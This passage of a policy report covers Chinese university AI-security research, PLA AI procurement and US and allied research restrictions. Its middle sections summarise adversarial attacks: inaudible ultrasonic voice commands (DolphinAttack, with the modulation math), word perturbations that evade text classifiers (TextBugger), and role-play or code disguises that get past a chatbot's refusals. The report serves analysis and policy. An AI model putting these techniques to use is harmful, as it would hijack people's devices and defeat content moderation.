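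Hangzhou Dianzi University is a separate institution that specializes in electronics. Joske lists it as supervised by SASTIND, and it has its own Type B laboratory. It also works with a provincial laboratory for "sensitive data protection and secrecy governance". The project listed beside that laboratory in Zhejiang Provincial Natural Science Foundation's *2025年度浙江省自然科学基金拟资助项目清单*, a list of proposed grants, is about running AI models that help doctors diagnose and treat tumors, although the laboratory's name suggests classified research.

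A third university with a similar name, Zhejiang University of Science and Technology, has a more openly military partner. In April 2017 it announced a joint radar institute with an office of China Aerospace's Eighth Research Academy, part of the missile maker CASC (*Laser and Millimeter Wave Radar Research Institute of Civil-military Integration*, 2017). Someone searching in English for "Zhejiang University" and "civil-military" could easily attribute this institute to Zhejiang University by mistake.

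### Commands that only a microphone can hear

Xu Wenyuan, who previously worked at the University of South Carolina, leads the Ubiquitous System Security Laboratory (USSLAB) in Zhejiang University's College of Electrical Engineering. USSLAB often attacks the microphone, camera or radar that supplies an AI model with data, so the model may work correctly and still respond to an event that never happened. The adversarial examples studied at Tsinghua, by contrast, usually exploit the way a model interprets an image.

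Its best-known paper is *DolphinAttack* by Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), which showed how to give a voice assistant orders that its owner cannot hear. The attacker records a command, *m*(*t*), and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone with a frequency *f* above 20,000 hertz, beyond the range of human hearing:

$$s(t) = \big(1 + m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f t)$$

A perfect microphone would pass on only ultrasound, and the phone's filter would remove it. Real microphones distort sound slightly, so their output also includes a small amount, *B*, of the signal's square:

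$$B\,s(t)^2 = \frac{B}{2}\big(1 + m(t)\big)^2\big(1 + \cos(4\pi f t)\big)$$

The filter removes the part with the cosine, which is ultrasonic too. What remains is

$$\frac{B}{2} + B\,m(t) + \frac{B}{2}\,m(t)^2$$

The middle term is the original command at normal speech frequencies, so the phone's own hardware has turned an inaudible signal back into speech. The last term is distortion, which is small if the command varies the tone only slightly. When *m* is 0.2, for instance, the distortion is a tenth as strong as the command.

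The team tested the attack on 16 devices with seven speech recognition systems, including Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. They made an iPhone start a video call, switched another phone to airplane mode and changed the destination in an Audi's navigation system. The attack's maximum range varied by device, from 2 to 175 centimeters. A portable version needed only a phone and about three dollars' worth of extra parts.

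The paper also proposed defenses, including a program that checks recordings for traces of the distortion. The program classified all 14 test recordings correctly, which is encouraging, but 14 recordings are far too few to show how often it would raise false alarms in a kitchen or a car.

The attack worked only from under two meters away, so an attacker had to get close to the victim. In 2018 a separate group at the University of Illinois extended the range of such attacks to about 7.6 meters by spreading the signal over many loudspeakers. The American work shows how quickly others can build on a published attack. These results are eight and nine years old and don't show whether current phones are vulnerable.

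USSLAB's work on cars has a closer military parallel. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2016, Xu and her student Yan Chen, with Liu Jianhao of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, presented attacks on the sensors of a parked Tesla. By jamming the car's radar, they made a vehicle in front of it disappear from the driver's display. Armed forces have jammed one another's radars since the Second World War, so the idea was not new to them. They might learn more from how a self-driving system behaves when one of its sensors fails, which would also be useful to carmakers.

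### Misspelled words and a disputed set of tests

Ji Shouling, who trained in the United States at Georgia Tech and Georgia State University, works on the robustness of AI models. In *TextBugger* (2018), Li, Ji and colleagues attacked programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, or whether a comment is abusive.

Text is harder to alter unnoticed than a picture, because changing one letter produces a visible mistake. TextBugger first finds the words that matter most to the program's answer by measuring how the answer changes without them. It then tries five changes to each important word: adding a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, using a lookalike character, or substituting a word with a similar meaning. It keeps the change that most weakens the program's original answer and moves on to the next word until the answer flips. For example, a program may not recognize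 "stup1d" as a word, even though a person still reads it as an insult.

The method succeeded against Amazon's commercial text service with every film review the team tried, taking an average of 4.61 seconds. The altered reviews kept 97 percent of their meaning by the team's measure, and human readers classified 94.9 percent of the altered texts correctly. The result is relevant to censors and content moderators, and to anyone trying to evade them. Two of the five authors worked at American universities, Illinois and Lehigh.

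Ji's group was less successful with DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing 16 attacks and 13 defenses under the same conditions. In a severe 2019 critique, Nicholas Carlini, an American specialist in the field, found errors in the code that made attacks look weaker than they were. The platform also tested defenses with pictures designed to fool undefended models. Like Google's 2017 competition, it scored each defense by its average result over all attacks instead of its worst. Someone who used DEEPSEC to select a model for dangerous work, military or civilian, would have been misled.

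### Cloud data and safer language models

Ren Kui, who led Zhejiang University's school of cyber security, came there from the University at Buffalo in New York. Much of his earlier research concerned cloud storage, including how a customer could check that a provider still had a file intact without downloading the whole file or showing its contents to an auditor.

That line of work won a provincial first prize for natural science. Zhejiang Provincial Government's *2022年度浙江省科学技术奖获奖名单（不含专用成果）* lists the winning subject as the theory and methods of data security and privacy in cloud computing. Ren shared the prize with four others, and the winning institutions were Zhejiang University, Wuhan University and City University of Hong Kong.

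More recently, Ren presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a language model that the university had developed with Huawei. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the partners had adapted it from DeepSeek's R1 using 1,000 Huawei AI chips, without DeepSeek's involvement. Huawei said that the model blocked nearly 100 percent of common harmful requests, which included politically sensitive content as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime. The share blocked fell to 40 percent when users disguised their requests through role-play or code.

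This is an unusually clear case of how much *anquan* can cover. The same training stops a model from helping criminals and from discussing subjects the Chinese government dislikes. Neither purpose is military, though a foreign laboratory might want to learn from the work on the first and object to the second.

Another researcher at the university, Wu Yingcai, works on tools that help people see whether a large model's safety training has succeeded. The Zhejiang Provincial Natural Science Foundation proposed to fund this work in 2025. A Wu Yingcai, probably the same person, attended the opening ceremony of the university's joint institute with the University of Illinois in September 2025 as a vice dean of the university's international campus, according to ZJU-UIUC Institute's *ZJUI Newsletter Vol.31* (2026).

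The grant list places Wu's project in a computer graphics laboratory now titled 全国重点实验室, literally "national key laboratory". The project and its funder are civilian, so the English label is already becoming a less reliable sign of defense work.

### Whether the defense ties reach these groups

A shared laboratory would be the most direct connection, but no known public document places Ren, Ji or Xu in any of the university's three defense laboratories. Colleagues of Ren or Ji could plausibly work in the Type B laboratory, since its field, high-performance embedded computing, is close to computer security. The unnamed laboratory is probably in the college of control science, while Xu's group is in electrical engineering. Joske's data list two outside partners for Xu's college, the American companies Rockwell Automation and National Semiconductor.

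The main papers do not acknowledge Chinese defense money either. *DolphinAttack* and *TextBugger* both acknowledge support from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, and Ji's work was also supported by a joint institute that the university ran with Alibaba. The intelligence ministry's money for cyber security research is harder to rule out, since all three groups work in or near that field. It could have gone to one of them or to any of the university's many other computer scientists, and no public evidence shows which.

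Coauthors and partners link the research to two companies, Qihoo 360 and Huawei. The United States put Qihoo 360 on the Entity List in 2020, four years after one of its employees worked with Xu on the Tesla attacks. Huawei had been on the list for six years when Ren presented their joint model. A foreign partner should take the Huawei project into account because it is a documented tie between a research group and a company that the United States restricts. It is not a tie to the PLA, and the project's published purpose was to make a chatbot refuse requests.

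Ren's prize shows how easily an institutional link can mislead. Wuhan University, which shared the prize, has the Type B laboratory that, according to Joske, has been accused of cyberattacks for the PLA. A screening program that matched institution names could link Ren to military hackers. A simpler explanation for the shared prize is that two of the other winners, Wang Qian of Wuhan and Wang Cong of Hong Kong, had been Ren's doctoral students in Chicago, and the three had published together on cloud storage since about 2009. The prize list does not mention the accused laboratory.

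The province's public prize list also would not show whether any of these researchers had won a military award. According to its title, the list excludes "special-use" results (专用成果), a term Chinese officials often use for defense and security work.

The public evidence establishes only that Xu, Ren and Ji work at a university that also has defense laboratories. How much that should count depends on how broadly one defines a risky partner. Joske advised foreign universities to avoid working with a Chinese institution on any technology that is also one of its defense research areas. His data list computer science and cyber among those areas at Zhejiang University. Read strictly, his advice would rule out joint work with the three researchers, regardless of who funded their research.

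Stoff and colleagues are strictest about formal defense ties. The lead author had urged governments to ban partnerships by default with institutions, or parts of institutions, that belong to the military, answer to a defense conglomerate or have an official defense designation. That rule would bar partnerships with the embedded computing laboratory but not with USSLAB, unless USSLAB turned out to have a designation of its own.

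A good argument for Joske's broader rule is that secrecy hides the evidence that would connect a group to a classified project, so a careful participant's papers would probably look as clean as those of an uninvolved group. A colleague with defense money can still ask a researcher without any for advice, and students may move between their laboratories. Checking a university also takes much less work than checking each of its professors.

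"Computer science" covers almost everything these researchers do, from work on radar to work on film reviews. It is also an unreliable sign of defense research in the data, since it appears in the entry for Yunnan Normal University, a former teachers' college for which Joske describes no defense work. A rule this broad would also have prevented *TextBugger*, whose American authors helped expose a weakness in an American company's product.

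The narrower line is the better starting point for open research, provided that partners check more thoroughly when a university has stronger defense ties. At a university with secret-level credentials, a foreign group has good reason to ask for a full list of the researcher's laboratory posts and grants, including grants not listed in papers. It could also ask whether students on the project will write classified theses. A refusal to answer would be a sound reason to keep unpublished attacks and sensitive data out of the collaboration, though it would not prove a military connection.

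### Companies around the university

None of these three groups is as clearly connected to a company as Zhu Jun's group at Tsinghua is to RealAI. The nearest candidate is Juntong, a Hangzhou AI security company with links to Zhejiang University. No known public record shows that Xu, Ren or Ji founded it, that the university owns shares in it, or that the PLA has bought anything from it. Its founders' previous jobs and its patents would be the best places to look for a more exact connection.

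Companies that aren't spin-offs can also use the groups' research. Alibaba, which paid for some of Ji's work, has to filter abusive and fraudulent text on its shopping sites. Huawei sells the chips used to train the safer DeepSeek model, so a successful model was also good publicity for its hardware. These are ordinary commercial reasons to fund a university, and company funding gives the groups a large source of money outside the defense system.

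Public contracts show little sign of military demand for Zhejiang's AI companies. Only five suppliers in the Georgetown data on PLA award notices are based in Zhejiang, although the province is home to Alibaba and to the camera maker Hikvision, a subsidiary of the military electronics group CETC. The PLA may prefer suppliers in Beijing and other centers of the defense industry, or it may buy Zhejiang's technology through contractors based elsewhere.

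## AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded to civilian universities

The PLA's award notices are the best public record of what civilian universities sell to the military. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024, the largest set in any published study they know of. The winners include Tsinghua and dozens of other civilian universities, and at least one of the contracts is about making AI reliable. But a single defense project at Tsinghua was probably worth more than all of the university's contracts in the data combined.

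### How the researchers found the contracts

The team searched a much larger pool of military procurement documents for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then checked each hit for certain words in the project's title and, separately, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to judge whether the purchase fit their definition of AI. If the two results differed, a person read the notice and decided. The team also used the model to extract the prices, winners and losing bidders, and checked some of its work by hand.

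The definition covers any non-medical purchase that may involve developing or using AI, including drones, specialized chips and data collection, so some of the contracts may involve little AI.

The method is also poorly suited to counting AI security contracts. The search terms include "adversarial network" and "adversarial training", but not the usual Chinese terms for an adversarial example (对抗样本) or robustness (鲁棒性). Under the title test, the phrase "*anquan* system" (安全系统) counted as a sign that a project was not about AI, presumably to exclude burglar alarms. Other words, such as "algorithm", would still have captured many contracts for testing or protecting AI, but some may be missing.

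Besides classified purchases, the data lack a batch of notices from January to April 2023, and more than a quarter of the notices give no price. The buyer was usually the PLA but sometimes a state defense company, so not every notice records a sale to the armed forces. The team looked closely only at the 338 of 1,560 winners that had at least two contracts, so the results below leave out universities with a single contract.

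Because of the missing months, the fairest way to measure growth is to compare the May through December totals for each year. Notices in that period rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or 20 percent, although the study gives the increase as 16 percent.

### Which universities won

Research institutions won 423 contracts. Almost half went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Seven Sons, which have worked with the military for decades. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, won 33. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University stands out with 15.

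| Civilian university | Contracts | ASPI risk rating in 2025 | Subject of one contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 15 | Not given in the study | Controlling a neural network that makes decisions |
| Tsinghua University | 7 | Very high | Virtual targets for drones |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 7 | Medium | Uncertainty in reinforcement learning |
| East China Normal University | 5 | Low | Navigation software for unmanned vehicles |
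| Nankai University | 3 | Low | Not given in the study |
| Beijing University of Technology | 3 | Not in the tracker | Navigation hardware for unmanned swarms |

McFaul and colleagues compared the universities that won contracts with ASPI's risk ratings. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, ASPI rated 29 as high or very high risk, and 21 of those were civilian. It rated 14 as medium or low risk, and the other eight were not in its tracker. Excluding the eight non-civilian universities rated high or very high risk, 22 of the remaining 43 had a medium or low rating or none at all.

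Anyone who screened Chinese partners by ASPI's rating alone would have had no strong warning about those universities. ASPI's ratings may still be right, since a few small contracts are weak evidence about a whole institution. East China Normal University, for example, won a contract for software that builds a labeled map of an unmanned vehicle's surroundings, which would be equally useful in a delivery robot. The contract is still a documented sale to a military buyer, and a foreign partner working on robot navigation there would want to know about it.

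Shanghai Jiao Tong's contracts are more clearly military. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes a Wall Street Journal article that described one for a maritime "kill web", a network that lets many sensors pass targets to many weapons. Others were for tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones quickly, and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies. The Journal counted 14 contracts and the Georgetown team counted 15, possibly because the team included one that a subsidiary of the university won.

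Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua also have formal agreements with defense companies. Shanghai Jiao Tong has signed several, including with the aircraft maker AVIC and the state shipbuilder. Its president promoted the university's work on military-civil fusion in a 2022 speech. In 2019, SASTIND announced that Tsinghua had signed strategic cooperation agreements with CASC and CASIC, China's two missile and spacecraft conglomerates. Tsinghua had earlier run a joint satellite laboratory with CASC, which closed in 2011.

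### A Chinese word for "adversarial" and "combat"

One of Tsinghua's seven contracts could be for the kind of research that Zhu Jun's group is known for, but its title is ambiguous. The title is 无人机XXAI对抗虚拟目标生成软件, which McFaul and colleagues translate as "a Certain Type of AI Adversarial Virtual Target Generation Software for UAVs" (drones). The buyer put "XX" in place of a detail it didn't want to publish. The ambiguous word is 对抗 (*duikang*), translated here as "Adversarial".

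*Duikang* means opposing or confronting someone. AI researchers use it to mean "adversarial", so an adversarial example is a *duikang* sample. Soldiers use it for combat and for exercises against an opposing force, and "electronic *duikang*" is electronic warfare. The longer phrase 对抗训练 (*duikang* training) is also ambiguous. AI researchers use it for training a network on attacks, while officers can use it for a mock battle. It is one of the study's search terms, so the search could have picked up notices about mock battles as well as machine learning.

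The title of Tsinghua's contract therefore has at least two plausible readings. The software might generate targets designed to fool a drone's image recognition, so that engineers can find the recognition system's weaknesses. This would be similar to the adversarial clothing on which Tsinghua researchers published research in 2026. Or the software might fill a simulator with computer-controlled enemies for drones to fight, which requires no knowledge of adversarial examples.

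McFaul and colleagues lean toward the first reading. They suggest the software may help stress-test drones' targeting systems, and they cite a paper on adversarial attacks against drones. But the wording seems to fit the second reading slightly better, because a specialist would normally write "*duikang* sample" for an adversarial example, and simulators need virtual targets. The original request for bids would probably settle the question, since requests usually describe the product in more detail.

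The study does not name the department or researcher that received this contract. Tsinghua has many engineers who could build a drone simulator, so even if the first reading is correct, it would not show that Zhu Jun's group did the work.

### Control and uncertainty

Shanghai Jiao Tong won a contract titled "Research on Bidirectional Control Method for Neural Network Decision-Making Module" (神经网络决策模块双向控制方法研究), according to a November 2023 notice. A decision-making module is the part of a system that chooses what to do, such as whether a drone should turn or climb. "Bidirectional" might mean that the module directs a machine while a person can correct the module, in which case the contract would be about keeping AI under human control. But engineers also use the word for ordinary links that carry signals both ways between two devices, and the title doesn't show which meaning is intended.

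Beijing Jiaotong's contract, the clearest of the three, was for a "Deep Reinforcement Learning Uncertainty Analysis Module and Verification Environment" (深度强化学习不确定性分析模块与验证环境开发). Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. The trained network will pick an action in any situation, even one unlike anything in its training, and it may give no sign that the choice is unreliable. Uncertainty analysis is meant to detect these unreliable choices.

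One common method is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. Suppose five networks estimate how well a move will turn out, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a familiar situation, they might answer 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.82. For a strange one, they might answer 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. The standard deviation measures how much they disagree:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i - \bar{q})^2}$$

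Here *q*ᵢ is one network's answer, *q̄* is the average and *n* is the number of networks. The result is about 0.014 for the familiar situation and 0.30 for the strange one. A system could send the decision to a person whenever the value is above 0.1. The notice's title doesn't indicate whether Beijing Jiaotong used this method.

A "verification environment" is probably a simulator for checking that the module works. The same product would be useful in a self-driving train or a power station, and AI safety researchers outside China study the same problem. The contract is evidence that a military buyer paid a civilian university, which ASPI rated only medium risk, to make AI more dependable.

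### Contract money and project money

Research institutions' contracts with a published price were worth $161,438 on average, while state-owned companies' contracts averaged $747,340. A few universities won contracts much larger than the research institutions' average. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, won one worth almost $700,000 for designing and checking an algorithm.

The defense project that You Zheng described at Tsinghua was worth about $15 million, as much as 93 average contracts.

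| Money | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's seven contracts | About $1.1 million | Estimate, at the average price |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong's 15 contracts | About $2.4 million | Estimate, at the average price |
| Tsinghua's defense project | About $15 million | You Zheng's 2018 article |
| All research institutions' contracts with a price | $43.4 million | Published prices |

The comparison is rough. You Zheng probably mentioned the project because it was unusually large, so it is not typical of research grants from the Central Military Commission. Other institutions may have shared the money, and the project predates the contracts by at least four and a half years. More than a third of the research institutions' contracts have no published price, and those could be larger.

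Even so, the gap is too large for most of these uncertainties to close. If Tsinghua kept only a tenth of the project's money, it would still have received $1.5 million, more than the estimate for all seven contracts. If the contracts without a price were worth the average, all research institutions together would have won about $68 million in two years, and this one project would equal more than a fifth of that.

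At Tsinghua, research projects probably bring in much more military money for AI than public contracts do. They also influence a laboratory more, because a large project can support students and equipment for years and let a team choose some of its own problems. A foreign scientist who wants to know whether a Chinese laboratory depends on the military should therefore ask about its research projects first. Finding no contracts in the award notices is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

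Contracts may be East China Normal University's main military income from AI, since it has five known contracts and no known project of Tsinghua's size. The same comparison isn't possible for other universities because there is no public list of the commission's research projects. The award notices are most useful for showing how widely the work has spread, because they include universities that few people would have thought to check.

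### What the PLA asks for

Requests for bids come before contracts, so they show what the military wants but not whether it gets it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, focusing on command, communications, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The researchers take this to mean that the PLA is trying out prototypes and doesn't expect all of them to succeed. These terms would also favor bidders who already have working software, such as a university group that has just published a method or a company that sells something similar.

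Some of the requests were for deepfakes. One described a system that would gather video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a searchable "fake sample library". Users could swap the faces or heads of people in a video with samples from the library, or generate whole scenes with sound. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. A third was for a propaganda kit that included deepfakes, translating loudspeakers and drones that broadcast messages.

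The PLA also wanted to detect fakes. One request specified four detection models and three sets of test data, covering both pictures and video. This is close to what RealAI sells. A buyer that makes deepfakes could also use a good detector to check which of its fakes are likely to go undetected. The requests don't name winners, so they provide no evidence that RealAI bid for any of this work.

Other requests match problems that Tsinghua's researchers have studied openly. The PLA asked for software to recognize people in camouflage, which is the reverse of designing clothes that hide people from cameras. For the gates of military bases, it wanted face recognition that could handle masks and resist spoofing, with "liveness" checks to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. A bank would have much the same requirements. The glasses that unlocked 19 phones in RealAI's test were an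 attack on this kind of system.

Probasco and colleagues warn that the titles of several satellite requests contain an ambiguous word, 目标 (*mubiao*). It can mean a target for a weapon, but it is also the ordinary word for any object that a camera system looks for. The full text of a request usually helps clarify which meaning is intended, but the space requests were unusually short.

The study does not count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several technologies at once. It also cannot show which requests led to a working product. Readers cannot check the requests themselves, because they are no longer online and the researchers chose not to cite individual documents. Other studies of Chinese procurement have the same weakness. A Reuters report on military use of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's models, carried by Taipei Times (2025) in October, was based partly on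 tenders collected by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Reuters found its own evidence that PLA-linked bodies wanted Huawei's chips, but could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen.

### Why Chinese defense writers distrust AI

Before the PLA published these requests, Chinese defense specialists had discussed among themselves why the military could not yet rely on AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discuss obstacles to using it. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

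Several writers worried about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system, and connected the problem to a shortage of data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and exercises are a poor substitute. Authors from a naval academy complained that the military still kept some of its records on paper. A network trained on too few examples handles new situations badly, and the writers feared that an enemy could fool such a network with adversarial examples. Some also worried that an enemy could tamper with the training data.

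They also worried that officers may not follow a recommendation that nobody can explain, and that a system people can't predict or control might fire on civilians or friendly troops, or turn a crisis into a war. Testing can reduce these risks, but the writers thought China's testing was weak, and some pointed out that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. They called for common standards, dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment, and standard datasets for evaluating missiles that use AI.

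One of the articles, from Tsinghua's Laboratory for High Technology, described China's military AI as still in its infancy compared with that of other powers. Bresnick thinks this may be an exaggeration. You Zheng and his coauthors gave the same laboratory as their first affiliation in 2020. Bresnick gives its Chinese name as 高技术实验室, which differs from the name of the Peak Technologies Laboratory that Tsinghua announced in 2017 (国防尖端技术实验室). The two names could still refer to the same laboratory.

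These articles are imperfect evidence of what the PLA thinks. Many of the authors had no access to secret programs, those who did could not write about them, and censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. The articles are also at least four years old, and AI has improved greatly since then. But the authors wrote for Chinese colleagues and had little reason to invent weaknesses. Beijing Jiaotong's contract also suggests that at least one military buyer was willing to pay for a remedy.

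The PLA therefore needs the skills of adversarial robustness researchers, and meeting that need would have mixed effects. A drone that can detect when its identification of a target is uncertain is less likely to hit an ambulance. But the writers also said that soldiers would be reluctant to use AI they didn't trust. If researchers make AI more dependable, commanders lose one of their main reasons for holding back and may give it tasks they would otherwise have left to people.

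## American and allied restrictions on working with listed Chinese universities

American universities may no longer spend Pentagon money on fundamental research with foreign institutions that the Pentagon has linked to problematic activity and placed on its Section 1286 list. The Pentagon added Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which won 15 of the Chinese military's AI contracts, in July 2026. The list includes only a policy center at Tsinghua and does not include Zhejiang University. An American scientist can therefore face a ban at one Chinese university and few restrictions at another with similar defense ties.

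The Section 1286 list controls research funding, while other American and allied rules control goods or people, so a university may be restricted under one rule but not another.

| Rule | Who has to obey it | What it restricts | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1286 list (US) | Universities with Pentagon research money | Spending that money on fundamental research with a listed institution | Activities that threaten US national security |
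| Entity List (US) | Anyone supplying items that fall under American export rules | Supplying a listed party without a license | Activities against US security or foreign policy interests |
| Proclamation 10043 (US, 2020) | Chinese graduate students and researchers who need a student or exchange visa | Entering the United States | Study, work or funding at an institution that supports military-civil fusion |
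| Sensitive technology research policy (Canada, 2024) | Applicants for federal research grants | Grants that would advance a sensitive technology | A researcher's ties to a named institution |
| Academic Technology Approval Scheme (Britain) | Many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects | Starting work without a certificate | Risk of helping foreign weapons programs |

### Rules about people

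President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020 to deny visas to Chinese students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. It defines military-civil fusion more narrowly than Chinese officials do, as the acquisition of foreign technology for China's armed forces. It exempts undergraduates but covers past ties, so a researcher who left a covered university ten years ago can still be refused a visa. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months, and the Biden administration kept the proclamation in force.

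The State Department has never published a list of the universities covered by the visa restriction. A graduate of Tsinghua or Zhejiang University therefore cannot look up whether their university is covered, and may find out only when a consular officer refuses the visa.

Since May 2024, Canada's federal research agencies have refused grants for projects that aim to advance a listed sensitive technology, such as AI, if a researcher on the grant is currently affiliated with or supported by an institution on a published list of institutions. The first version of that list had about 100 institutions, most of them Chinese. It concentrated on military academies and defense universities, and does not appear to have included Tsinghua, Zhejiang University or Shanghai Jiao Tong.

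Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, the Foreign Office examines each applicant and the proposed research. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt. The scheme has no public list of universities. Officials can judge each Tsinghua graduate individually, which a list alone wouldn't allow, but outsiders can't see how consistent their decisions are.

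### Why export controls leave open papers alone

The Entity List includes the Seven Sons and some civilian universities, such as the University of Science and Technology of China. A listing still allows some scientific contact, because American export rules exempt most open research.

The exemption goes back to NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued in September 1985. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The government was supposed to classify any such research it wanted to keep from foreigners. Export rules follow the same idea and don't cover published information or research results that scientists are free to publish and intend to publish.

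An American can write an open paper on adversarial examples with someone at an Entity List university without an export license. The exemption that allows this covers information but not equipment, so it does not apply to sending that person a server. It can also be lost if a company pays for the research and reserves the right to keep the results secret.

The American law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the directive's premise, that openness is a strategic advantage for the United States, is under pressure. The Section 1286 ban shows how strong that pressure is, because it applies specifically to fundamental research, which export controls leave alone. The government hasn't made this research illegal, but the Pentagon will no longer pay for it.

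### How a warning list became a funding ban

Congress ordered the list in Section 1286 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, the list at first consisted mainly of the Seven Sons, a few PLA academies, and some Russian and Iranian institutions. Civilian universities began to appear in 2025. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) shows that Chongqing University and Dalian University of Technology were added that June.

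The ban took effect with fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. By law, the Pentagon may not use its funds for that year to support fundamental research that a university conducts with a listed institution. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for individual grants or contracts if doing so serves national security.

The Pentagon's own policy is stricter. In March, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, released the policy in a decision matrix, a table for officials who review research proposals. The policy also forbids the use of a listed institution's equipment, and it applies to 13 government lists, including the Entity List. The previous matrix referred to only four lists, according to *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

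The matrix carries out a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the memorandum bars fundamental research grants to companies on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. It also orders more spot checks of existing grants, a shared record of risk reviews, and automated vetting where practicable. The matrix dates the memorandum January 7, 2026, but the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* gives December 9, so Michael may have signed it weeks before the department issued it.

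That committee, which investigates the Chinese Communist Party, had pressed for tighter rules. In September 2025 it reported finding about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that involved Chinese partners. In more than 700 of them, the partner had ties to China's defense research and industry.

Enforcement followed in August 2026, when the Department of War told 30 American universities to review their ties with listed institutions. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that universities risked losing federal funding if they didn't. By October, the reviews had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026).

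### The July 2026 additions

On July 23, 2026, the Pentagon added more than 25 institutions to its list, by the University of Illinois's count, including Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University. The list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

*Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026), a South China Morning Post report, described the update as extending the restrictions beyond institutions with military links. That description is hard to accept for Shanghai Jiao Tong, given its contracts for a maritime "kill web" and drone swarms. Kharon adds that a national laboratory in the university's materials school worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, and that at least five of the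 university's schools hold licenses for military-quality work.

Kharon's evidence on Fudan is less direct. The university's microelectronics school cites military-civil fusion as a guiding goal. In July 2025, Fudan also signed a cooperation agreement with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company whose customers include the PLA. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List two months later. The agreement ties Fudan to the company, but it does not make the PLA a customer of the university.

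China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "generalizing the concept of national security" and of "politicizing, weaponizing and instrumentalizing scientific cooperation". The state-run China Daily reported the objection in *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The objection is weak if it means that these universities do no military work, but stronger as a complaint about how broadly the Pentagon drew the restriction. The restriction now cuts off Pentagon-funded work with every department at Shanghai Jiao Tong because of a missile laboratory in the materials school.

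The Pentagon could have been more selective by listing individual laboratories, as it did elsewhere on the same list. Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Central South University and Shenzhen University each appear only through one defense laboratory. An entry for a whole university is easier to enforce and harder to evade by moving a project to another part of the university. But the list doesn't include reasons for individual entries, so outsiders can't tell why the Pentagon listed only a laboratory in some cases and the entire university in others.

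### Who is on the lists now

The Department of War published the current list in July 2026, although its title is *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. The list treats the institutions discussed so far very unevenly.

| Institution | Status on the Section 1286 list |
|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Shandong universities | Whole university |
| Hangzhou Dianzi University | Whole university |
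| Tsinghua University | Only its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) |
| Zhejiang University | Not listed |
| Tsinghua's and Zhejiang University's defense laboratories | Not listed |
| Zhejiang Lab | Not listed |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed AI and networking laboratory in Shenzhen | Not listed |

The list includes CISS, the policy research center that reported on the July 2026 seminar on military AI, but not Tsinghua's laboratory for air-to-air missiles. Of the six civilian universities whose PLA contracts appeared in the earlier table, only Shanghai Jiao Tong is listed. An institution's absence from the list does not mean that it does no defense work.

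Searching the Pentagon's list by English name can miss a listed university or point to the wrong one. The list misspells Hangzhou Dianzi as "Hangzhao Dianzi" and Xi'an Jiaotong as "Xi'an Jiatong". It also gives "Xi'an University of Technology" as another name for 西安工业大学, although a different university, 西安理工大学, uses that English name. A scientist with a partner at 西安理工大学 would have to compare the Chinese characters to see that the entry refers to the other university.

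Neither Tsinghua nor Zhejiang University was on the Commerce Department's Entity List in mid-2025, and there is no known listing of Zhejiang Lab or Peng Cheng Laboratory. The department changes the list several times a year, so anyone about to ship equipment to one of these institutions should check the current version.

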